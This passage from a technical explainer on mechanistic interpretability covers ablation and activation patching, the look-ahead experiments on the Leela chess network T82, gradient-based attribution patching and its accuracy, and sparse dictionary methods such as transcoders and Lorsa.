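Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many positions. Neither requires a corrupted position. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value from another actual position. If that position is a chosen corrupted copy, resample ablation is the same as the patch described above.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a head adds 2.0 to a move's logit in the clean position, 1.5 in the average position and 0.2 in the corrupted one, and nothing else reacts to it:

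| Replacement | Head's contribution afterwards | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.0 |
| Average over positions | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from the corrupted position | 0.2 | −1.8 |

Zero ablation removes everything the head adds, including the 1.5 that it adds in almost any position. Mean ablation removes only what is specific to this position. Substituting the corrupted value removes what depends on the particular change to the board.

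Zero is also an unusual value for many activations. The network may never produce it in normal use, so later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analyzing reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), calls zero ablation out-of-distribution by construction and recommends it only where no contrasting pair of inputs exists. In Leela, zeroing a head's output also causes the next normalization to rescale everything else in the stream. Replacing an activation with its average is somewhat safer, but an average over thousands of boards may not resemble the activation on any of them. Zeroing one attention weight is much less drastic, because heads already give most squares a weight close to zero.

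Another way to corrupt an input is to add random noise to it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with exchanging a key word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLPs on recalling a fact was two to five times as high with noise as with an exchange. In the smaller GPT-2, noise even made a head that normally helps with the task look harmful, and largely removed its usual attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend the exchange because the network then still processes an ordinary input. In chess, this favors moving a piece or adding a pawn over adding noise to the vector for a square such as h6, since the noisy vector would not correspond to any piece.

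### Necessary or sufficient

Jenner and colleagues test for necessity by copying corrupted activations into the clean run, which is also called *noising*. *Denoising* instead copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests for sufficiency, at least in that corrupted position.

The two directions can give opposite answers about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with logic gates, and the same happens with simple formulas for a logit. Let features A and D both be 1 on the clean board and 0 on the corrupted one, so that the logit is 3 on the clean board and 0 on the corrupted one:

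| Logit | Corrupted A into the clean run | Clean A into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| 2A + D | 3 → 1 | 0 → 2 |
| 3 × A × D | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 3 × max(A, D) | 3 → 3 | 0 → 3 |

When the features' effects add, noising and denoising both give A an effect of 2. When the move needs both features, only noising detects A, because restoring A alone leaves D corrupted. When either feature is enough, only denoising detects A.

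Denoising is also biased toward late components. Copying the clean final vectors at a move's start and landing squares into the corrupted run restores the move's clean logit exactly, but this only shows that the policy head reads those squares. A late activation contains the results of all the clean layers before it, so it can restore the move even when an earlier component determined the choice. Measuring success by a logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that merely damages the corrupted run will usually lower the logit of that run's top answer the most, which makes the right answer appear to gain.

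Noising can underestimate the effect of a component that has a backup. In some language models, later heads compensate when a head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so noising showed only the remaining 30%.

The original chess experiments all use noising, so they don't show that inserting the clean activations into another position would make the network play the move.

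### A weaker network picks the puzzles and the corruptions

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead, meaning that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line (the principal variation) of at least three moves. Many of these puzzles can be solved by rules of thumb. To remove them, the researchers used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters compared with 109 million in the Leela network T82.

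A puzzle stayed in the set if the weak network gave each of the player's moves in the best line at most 10% and T82 gave each of them at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced. Otherwise, the third move would depend on which reply came, and there would be no single future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. (Cruz, who reused them, gives the 10% threshold as 5% and the threshold for the reply as 70%, so the two descriptions can't both be right. Sandmann and colleagues got 23,601 puzzles when they applied the criteria themselves.)

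T82 normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, so a corrupted board would have needed a matching corrupted history. Jenner and colleagues first tried replacing the history with blanks or copies of the current board. This mostly made little difference but sometimes changed the output a lot for no clear reason. They therefore fine-tuned the network to play without history. The fine-tuned version plays as well as the original, and the heads they had already examined seemed to work as before. Strictly speaking, their results and Cruz's are about this fine-tuned copy.

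For each puzzle, they then generated a few hundred slightly altered boards. Each adds one pawn, removes one pawn or moves one other piece to an empty square, and boards that break the rules of chess drop out. An altered board had to meet three conditions:

1. T82's probability for the winning move falls below 10%. Without such a fall there would be nothing for patching to find.
2. The weak network's log-odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. This excludes changes that spoil the move in an obvious way, such as an enemy pawn that attacks its landing square.
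3. The position doesn't become much better for the player by T82's own evaluation. This excludes changes that simply create a more attractive move, for example by leaving the enemy queen en prise.

Among the boards that met all three, they took the one that changed the weak network's move distribution the least.

The procedure is clever because it automatically finds a small detail that affects the strong network's output but has little effect on the weak one's. It assumes, however, that responding to such a detail requires look-ahead. The strong network has 280 times as many parameters, so it can also store many more rules of thumb, and some of these probably pass the filter too. Jenner and colleagues chose the cutoffs by looking at a few examples and didn't tune them on the patching results, which rules out one source of bias toward the answer they hoped for.

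### The landing square of the third move

Patching one square at a time showed that the important squares change from layer to layer. In the example, the early layers depend most on h6, where the boards differ. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 matters most. For the reasons given earlier, h6 has to matter in the early layers, and g6, where the first move lands, has to matter in the late ones. But no piece has to land on h4 until the third move, and the policy head doesn't read h4 to score the knight move.

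The averages over all puzzles show the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowers the log-odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the corrupted square and the first move's landing square. That maximum averages 0.55, less than a third of the effect of the third move's square, even though the largest of 61 effects will be sizable partly by chance.

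We can't easily tell what share of the corruption's effect 1.88 represents. Under the selection rules, changing the board lowers the log-odds by at least 2.2 (from a probability of 50% or more to one below 10%), and in many puzzles the drop must be much larger. Zhang and Nanda divide a patch's effect by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a value of 1 means the patch accounts for the whole gap. A similar figure for each puzzle would have helped.

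It remains unclear why the map shows no special importance for the landing square of the opponent's reply, and why the squares that pieces leave matter much less than those where they land. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in forced lines, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Cruz also finds that patching the starting squares has a negligible effect.

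Jenner and colleagues got much the same pattern when they measured the log-odds of a win instead of the log-odds of the move. The log-odds of a win come from the network's value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss from the same final vectors as the policy head.

### One attention weight

Next, they patched the outputs of the 360 attention heads one at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one by which the first move's landing square attends to the third move's. In the example, this moves information from h4 to g6. The head's position in the network is consistent with this, since h4 loses importance and g6 gains it at about this depth.

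To test this, they set that single weight to zero and left the other 4,095 as they were. The log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is surprisingly large, given that the network has about 1.5 million attention weights for a position.

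Patching L12H12's whole output shows only that the head matters in some way, while zeroing one weight shows that its transfer of information from one particular square to another matters. But the fall was less than 1.5 in most puzzles. In those cases, either other heads carry the information back or the move depends less on it.

### Piece-movement heads

Information about the third move is useful only if the network can compute what the move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues suspected that heads with chess-like attention patterns help with this computation. They inspected the patterns and found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves, spread fairly evenly over the layers. Maia-3 has a knight head too. Such a pattern doesn't prove much by itself, since Monroe and Chalmers saw similar patterns persist after the piece had left the board.

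Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square. If the third move takes a rook from d4 to h4, the intervention zeroes every weight in the 29 rook heads with which a square other than d4 or h4 attends to h4. The network can then still process the rook move itself, but not what the rook would do next from h4. They used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, because otherwise there might be no consequences left to compute.

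In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. This effect is larger than that of the single weight in L12H12, but the intervention is also far larger, zeroing 29 × 63 = 1,827 weights for a rook move. The result is convincing because blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square in place of h4. General damage from zeroing many weights would have shown up in both controls.

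The heads probably also serve simpler functions, such as representing which pieces currently attack each other. The experiment doesn't fully separate these functions from look-ahead. For example, if a rook is about to make a strong move to a square, that square's connections along its rank and file may already matter in the current position.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The last experiment involved no intervention. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move lands from T82's activations, and modeled it on the attention score of L12H12. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, the probe assigns a probability to every square $y$ as the landing square $t_3$ of the third:

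$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U h_y) \cdot (V h_{t_1}) + c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the residual stream at square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that reduce its 768 numbers to 32. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from. The probes were trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the other 30%.

The probe's accuracy in predicting the landing square peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. This is still above the 1.6% expected from guessing uniformly among 64 squares, so the probe can learn something from regularities in the puzzles, but most of the 92% comes from what T82 learned in training.

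The figure is high partly because the data set contains only forced lines that the network solves. A random network is also a fairly weak baseline. The third move might be predictable even from the activations of a strong network that relies on rules of thumb and doesn't look ahead, if good attacking squares stand out for other reasons. The probe is more informative together with the patching results, which show that the network uses information on the same square.

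### Too many sacrifices

Filtering raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that just moved, often because the player sacrificed it. The weak network rarely finds sacrifices, so selecting the puzzles it fails also selects for sacrifices.

All the effects are stronger in puzzles where the first two landing squares are the same. Jenner and colleagues also report results separately for puzzles where they differ, and there most of the effects are smaller but keep the same form. The exception is L12H12. In those puzzles, zeroing its weight from the third to the first landing square has less effect than zeroing its other 4,095 weights, and the effect of patching the whole head is also much smaller. The averages for the full set mostly describe sacrifices, so a set with the original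 mix would presumably have given lower averages.

When both moves land on g6, it is also unclear whether a patch there disturbs the knight's move or the pawn's capture. In puzzles where the two moves land on different squares, the reply's landing square is not unusually important, so g6 probably matters because the first move lands there.

Sandmann and colleagues found a similar pattern of effects in puzzles that T82 gets wrong, so the requirement that it solve the puzzle turned out to matter less.

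### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

Cruz used the same fine-tuned network and the same methods but sorted the puzzles by type from the start. Each puzzle gets a code with one digit per move. The first landing square is 1, the next new one is 2, and so on. The knight sacrifice above has the code 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. A puzzle with three different landing squares is 123, and 122 means that the player's second move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

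Cruz used the roughly 22,000 existing puzzles for lines of three and five moves and collected about 2,200 new ones for lines of seven, in which the seventh move is the player's fourth. The experiments were the same three as before: patching squares and heads, zeroing single attention weights, and training probes. Cruz reports patching results only for puzzle types with more than 50 examples.

In most types with five moves, the landing square of the fifth move has a noticeable effect on the choice of the first. How strong it is depends mainly on the last three moves of the line:

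| How the line ends | Example | Effect of patching the last landing square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then lands elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The same order holds for the third move in lines of three, where 112 shows the largest effect, then 123, then 122. Cruz concludes that the network handles moves at different distances with similar mechanisms, which respond to a pattern of landing squares wherever it occurs in the line. This is plausible, but the rule comes from the same data it describes, and it has exceptions. For instance, in puzzles of type 12334, L12H12 mainly carries information from the third move's square, although the rule predicts the fifth move's square.

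The evidence is much weaker for the seventh move. Patching its landing square has a small effect in most puzzle types, and for the type 1123456 the probe predicts that square only slightly better than a probe on a random network does. These puzzles are also easier than the others. Too few passed the original filter, so Cruz allowed the weak network up to 20% on the first move and dropped the condition on the opponent's reply. A landing square can also matter for reasons unrelated to future moves. If the seventh move captures an undefended rook, for example, the rook is already on that square and may influence the first move directly. "Up to seven moves ahead" fairly describes the furthest detectable effect, but the evidence is solid only to about five moves.

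Probes can read the landing squares of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) with high accuracy, but patching those squares has no significant effect in any type where they are distinct from the player's squares. Cruz thinks the network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching single squares doesn't reveal.

### Different heads for different puzzles

L12H12 is more specialized than the first study suggested. In type 112, patching it lowers the log-odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. In types 122 and 123, no head stands out. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 have a larger effect than L12H12.

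In longer lines, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first, and in some types from the fifth to the third. Its effect is greatest when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries information from the third move's square to the first in some five-move types, and its effect is larger when the line doesn't end in mate. Jenner and colleagues averaged over mating and non-mating lines, so they were unlikely to notice a head like L12H17.

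The two heads in layer 11 show why one should use more than one kind of intervention. Patching their outputs has a clear effect in some types, but zeroing their attention weights between the landing squares of the line has little effect. They must affect the move through other squares or in combination with other heads, but how they do so isn't known.

### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and left open whether the network compares several. Cruz looked for positions in which T82 gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and in which the reply and third move that follow each have a probability of at least 70%. Neither player could have a quick mate in the recorded best line, the four landing squares of the player's moves had to be distinct, and the corrupted board had to suit both lines. These criteria left 609 of about 4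 million Lichess puzzles.

We call the lines A and B. Patching the landing square of B's first move makes A's first move more likely. This is almost inevitable, because the patch lowers the logit of B's first move and the softmax shifts probability to the other moves. Patching the landing square of B's *third* move often has the same effect, even though that square has no direct connection to either first move. The network therefore seems to rate B's first move partly by what it makes possible later. Likewise, patching the landing square of A's third move often makes B's first move more likely.

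The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one clear line, and they vary between puzzle types. Cruz had 36 to 111 puzzles of each type. In L12H12, information flows from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between the two lines. This suggests that the network evaluates the lines side by side and that they compete only through the scores of their first moves. A search procedure would do more, for example by dropping one line after finding a refutation.

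Cruz also searched the 4 million puzzles for positions in which both of the network's favorite first moves lead to mate on the third move, but found none and constructed some by hand. In these positions, L12H12 did connect the third move of one line with the first move of the other. The constructed positions were probably unlike anything in T82's training data, and the network sometimes missed both mates.

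## Estimating many interventions at once with gradients

A map of all 64 squares and 15 layers takes 960 forward passes per position. Patching every head's output in T82 one square at a time takes 64 × 15 × 24 = 23,040 passes, and patching every attention weight takes about 1.5 million. At roughly the pace of Jenner and colleagues, 21.6 million passes a day, patching the head outputs takes a minute and a half for one puzzle and more than three weeks for all 22,500. Large language models need many more passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B for a single text of 1,024 tokens.

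Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

### A straight-line estimate

Let $a$ be an activation on the clean board, $a'$ the same activation on the corrupted board, and $y$ the log-odds of the move. A real patch measures $y(a') - y(a)$ with the rest of the clean run as its starting point. Over a small enough change, $y$ is close to a straight line in $a$, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

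$$y(a') - y(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a y(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a y$ lists how fast the log-odds change with each entry of $a$. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, yields the gradients for every activation in the network. The procedure is therefore:

1. Run the clean position and save all activations.
2. Run the corrupted position and save all activations.
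3. Run backward from the move's log-odds in the clean run and save all gradients.
4. For each activation, multiply the corrupted value minus the clean value by the gradient, and add up the entries.

A negative result predicts that the patch would lower the move's score. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* puts the speed-up at 30,000 times for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a text of 100 tokens. The same calculation gives 5,760 times for T82's head outputs and 240 times for the map of squares and layers.

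Nanda took the gradient on the corrupted run, which estimates the effects of denoising. The chess experiments used noising, so estimating their results requires the gradient from the clean run.

The estimate can be accurate even when components interact. If the logit is 3 × A × D and both features fall from 1 to 0, the clean gradient for A is 3 and the estimate is −3, which matches the effect of patching A alone. The estimate fails when the output curves as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$.

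The target metric can also add curvature. Suppose a patch lowers a move's logit by 5, leaves its rivals alone, and the move starts at 99%. Its log-odds fall by exactly 5, as the gradient predicts. Its probability falls by 59 points, but the gradient predicts only 5 because probability is nearly flat at 99%. KL divergence, a common measure of how far the output has moved from the original distribution, is useless here because it is zero before any patch and can't go lower, so its gradient is also zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids it for this reason. Log-odds and logit differences don't have this problem.

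### Flat regions

Suppose a unit outputs min(x, 1), where x is 2 on the clean board and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is a drop of 1. The output is flat around x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimated drop is also 0. The gradient at x = 0 is 1, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives an estimated drop of 2, which is too large by 1.

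Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over points between the two values. With four steps, the midpoints are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. The gradients there are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1 is correct. With enough steps the method is exact for any single activation, since adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. (Four steps are enough here because the bend lies exactly halfway.)

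Attention often produces such flat regions. Suppose a head at g6 attends almost only to h4, whose score is ahead of everything else by 6, and the corrupted board removes this lead. The weight on h4 falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The gradient at 0.998 is so small that the estimated fall is only 0.015, about 3% of the true one.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia, a family of open language models. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, the two vectors whose product gives an attention score. Their improved method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only from the weights onward. In the example, the fall from 0.998 to 0.5 would be exact, and only its effect on the move would be estimated. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two more forward passes.

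The size of the patched activation also affects the estimate's accuracy. Nanda found the estimates decent for head outputs and bad for the residual stream, and normalization is a large part of the reason. Suppose a normalization divides a vector by its length, the readout is the second entry of the result, and a patch replaces (0, 5) with (5, 0). The readout falls from 1 to 0, but the estimated change is zero because the readout is at its maximum at (0, 5), where its gradient is zero. Holding the length fixed at 5 gives an estimated change of −5/5 = −1, which is correct because both vectors have that length. Nanda recommends holding the length fixed, though Kramár and colleagues didn't test how much it helps.

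Gradient estimates are probably least accurate for whole residual vectors because Leela applies normalization repeatedly. They are also least needed there, since actually patching those vectors is computationally feasible.

### Effects that cancel

A component's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Suppose patching a head directly lowers a move's logit by 2.0, but also makes a later head suppress the move less, which raises the logit by 1.8. The true total effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by just 10%, the estimated total is −2.0 + 1.98 = −0.02, a tenth of the true effect. This error seems likely in Othello-GPT, where neurons in the last layer lower the scores of legal moves that earlier neurons raise.

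AtP\* includes a remedy called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. For the example in a 15-layer network, blocking the suppressing head's layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the first head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 13 gives 0.02. The score is (2.0 + 0.26)/14 = 0.16, eight times the plain estimate.

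This score no longer estimates the effect, though. A head whose two effects cancel perfectly would score 0.14 despite a true effect of zero. GradDrop misses fewer components but produces more false alarms like this one, which is a reasonable tradeoff if real patching follows to catch them. Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation depends on the particular pair of inputs, so GradDrop helps less with averages over many pairs. It is therefore more useful for explaining one move than for finding the heads that matter across thousands of puzzles.

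### Scoring the connections

A head's total effect doesn't show which later components pass it on. In T82, for example, one might want to know how much of a rook head's influence goes through L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Edge attribution patching scores such a connection as

$$(u' - u) \cdot \nabla_{v}\, y$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the sending component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\nabla_v y$ is the gradient at the receiving component's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy rank all edges by the absolute value of this score and keep the top $k$ as a circuit, meaning the part of the network that supposedly does the job. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 Small on the order of 10,000. T82 has about 67,000, counting one input per head and ignoring squares. Each would need its own run with real patching.

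*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines edge scores with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. The method moves the network's input in steps from the corrupted version to the clean one and averages the gradients at each step. All activations change together, so the average doesn't converge to the effect of any single patch, however many steps are used. In chess, the intermediate inputs would also be strange, because if the two boards differ by a pawn on h6, the halfway input has half a pawn there.

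Another version interpolates the activations themselves, one layer at a time. This avoids board inputs that contain half a pawn, but multiplies the compute by the number of layers. With five steps on T82, it needs 75 gradient runs instead of five.

Hanna and colleagues also show that a ranking can agree well with real patching and still miss something essential. In a subject-verb agreement task, the plain edge method's top 250 or so edges overlapped more with those from real patching than EAP-IG's did. But the plain method's circuit reproduced the model's behavior poorly, probably because it lacked one crucial edge from the input to the first MLP.

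### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use the following ones for transformers:

- Normalization: treat the divisor as a constant.
- Nonlinear units: write the output as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant.
- Attention: treat the attention weights as constants.
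- Products of two signals: halve the gradient, so that the product doesn't count twice.

For the unit that passes on min(x, 1), the factor at x = 2 is 0.5, so the rule gives −2 × 0.5 = −1, the right answer from one backward pass. This is partly luck. If the corrupted value is 0.5 instead of 0, every method except the real patch gets it wrong:

| Method | Change if corrupted x = 0 | Change if corrupted x = 0.5 |
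|---|---|---|
| Real patch | −1 | −0.5 |
| Gradient at the clean value | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | −2 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, four midpoints | −1 | −0.375 |
| Relevance rule | −1 | −0.75 |

The attention rule treats attention weights as constants, so a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. That seems a serious omission for a chess network, where a component might act by shifting a head's attention from g6 to h4.

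The product rule raises a different problem for Leela, whose policy head multiplies a source vector by a target vector. In the earlier two-component example with a logit of 7, removing component 1 from both squares lowers the logit by 4, but the plain gradient predicts a fall of 6. Halving the gradient's estimate gives 3, which is component 1's share when the cross terms are split equally. Relevance propagation is designed to produce scores that add up to the output, so it tends to give shares rather than removal effects.

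### How close the estimates come

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from language models. A common test is indirect object identification, in which the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something away, and has to name Mary as the recipient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with real patching on 100 pairs of such sentences in eight models. The most dramatic difference was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance propagation. Relevance propagation also did clearly better on the residual stream. It gained less on attention outputs, where plain gradients already work better than they do on the other components.

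A correlation can be high even if the sizes are wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, therefore measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Plain attribution patching had errors between 7% and 69% over 14 combinations of model and task. Four of them give a fair picture:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
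|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 43% | 41% |

The next term in the Taylor expansion is the second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and little to the curvature of the patched neuron itself. The policy-head example fits this well. Its second-order term is +2, and adding this to the first-order estimate of −6 gives the exact effect, −4. But when the patch is too large for the expansion, as in Pythia-410M, the extra term can double the error.

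The 41% in the last row is suspicious. Zhang and Wang apply integrated gradients to each head separately, so the estimate should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, and ten steps is quite a lot. Their own multi-step correction also plateaus at 41%. This could mean that the estimated and measured interventions differ, in which case part of the 52% isn't caused by attribution patching.

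The correction's practical value is doubtful because it takes two backward passes per head, while actually patching the head takes one forward pass and has no error. Zhang and Wang suggest using the size of the second-order term to flag unreliable estimates, but calculating that term takes as much computation as the correction itself, so it seems simpler to patch the doubtful heads directly.

Their results do show why low-ranked components need checking. One head in GPT-2 Small ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across inputs of the same task. They measure the error exactly by patching a few components, then use those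 measurements to correct the other estimates. In chess, puzzles with the same pattern of landing squares might count as the same task, but this is untested.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ask how well the top-ranked edges reproduce the model's behavior. They keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, give the others their values from an altered input, and measure how much of the model's logit difference survives. The score is the average distance from full recovery, so 0 is best:

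| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, input steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activation steps | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

EAP-IG with input steps did best on average across all tasks and models. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer examples. Real patching also measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a method approximates real patching.

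GIM, a modified backward pass from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), illustrates the difference. It targets the kind of score the benchmark uses, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for single heads in 12 of 13 tests. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, may be the current leader. It reports first place on the benchmark's edge leaderboard.

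### From language models to chess

No published work appears to compare gradient estimates with real patching on Leela, Maia-3 or Othello-GPT. Jenner and colleagues used real patching, as did Cruz, and Lin and colleagues rerun BT4 for every feature they remove. *MINAR* (2026) adapts edge attribution to graph neural networks that learn algorithms, so the method can in principle work outside language models. But all the accuracy figures above come from language models, and Kramár and colleagues caution that results could differ for networks with other designs. Leela's attention, normalization and policy head all differ from those of the tested models.

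The missing test would be easy to run. Patching all 23,040 head outputs in 40 puzzles would take about an hour, at a minute and a half per puzzle.

### A procedure with checks

Until someone runs that test, each study can check its own estimates. For the head outputs of one position in T82, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted board, and use log-odds or a logit difference as the target.
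2. Estimate all 23,040 effects with gradients and rank them by absolute value. For queries and keys, recompute the attention weights first.
3. Patch the top 200 for real and replace their estimates with the measured effects.
4. Patch 300 of the others for real, chosen at random.
5. Patch each of the 360 heads on all 64 squares at once. A large effect from a head with only low-ranked outputs points to a miss.

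This takes 860 real patches. The random sample shows whether misses are common. If none of the 300 has an effect above a chosen threshold, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the remaining outputs do. But 1% is more than 200 outputs, and the sample would include a single important one only 1.3% of the time. Step 5 can catch some of what the sample misses, although effects on different squares can cancel. Kramár and colleagues repeatedly patch random subsets to get a statistical upper bound on the largest effect that the ranking missed.

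The results should include the rank correlation between estimated and real effects, the share of estimates with the right sign, the average error relative to the largest real effect, and the number of low-ranked outputs above the threshold. They should cover the top 200 and the random 300 separately, because a high correlation over both together may reflect only the gap between the two groups.

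## Attributing the move to learned sparse features

Patching and its gradient estimates measure how much a head or neuron affects a move. But if a head has several unrelated functions, a large effect doesn't show which function mattered. Dictionary learning addresses this by expressing the network's activations in terms of many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Lin and colleagues did this for every attention and MLP layer of BT4, then traced single moves back through features such as "own pawn on this square".

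### Why heads and neurons can be poor units

A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if few features are active at once. This is called superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first is active, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that ignores negative values detects only the first feature. When the second and third are active together, the vector is (−1, 0), and its dot product with each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active together.

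If the two dimensions are neurons, the first neuron responds to all three features. Ablating it damages all three at once, and any attribution to it mixes their effects.

Attention heads can have the same problem, which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls attention superposition. One head may do several jobs or share a job with other heads. In language models, for example, the heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also deal with acronyms and copying. About a quarter of the attention units that He and colleagues extracted from a small language model drew on more than one of its original heads. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that one first-layer feature in Othello-GPT needed two heads, while a single head supplied practically all of each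 main contribution to a third-layer feature.

### Autoencoders, transcoders and sparse attention

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation $x$ from a few active features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, and each entry is the activation of one feature. The matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that this feature adds. Training minimizes

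$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second pushes most activations to zero. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

An autoencoder shows which features an activation contains, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder takes the input $x$ of an MLP and predicts its output $y$:

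$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

A transcoder computes its features from the MLP's input using one linear map and a selection step, so analysts can trace an active feature back to its causes without going through the MLP's neurons.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, does the same for an attention layer. It replaces a few dozen heads with thousands of much simpler ones. Each computes attention weights $A_{ij}$ in the usual way, but carries only a single number from one token to another:

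$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output at } i = z_i\, w_O$$

Here $w_V$ is the direction the head reads and $w_O$ is the direction it writes. Only the heads with the largest $z_i$ at a token stay active, and training minimizes the squared error between their summed output and the original layer's output. Lin and colleagues call these small heads features too.

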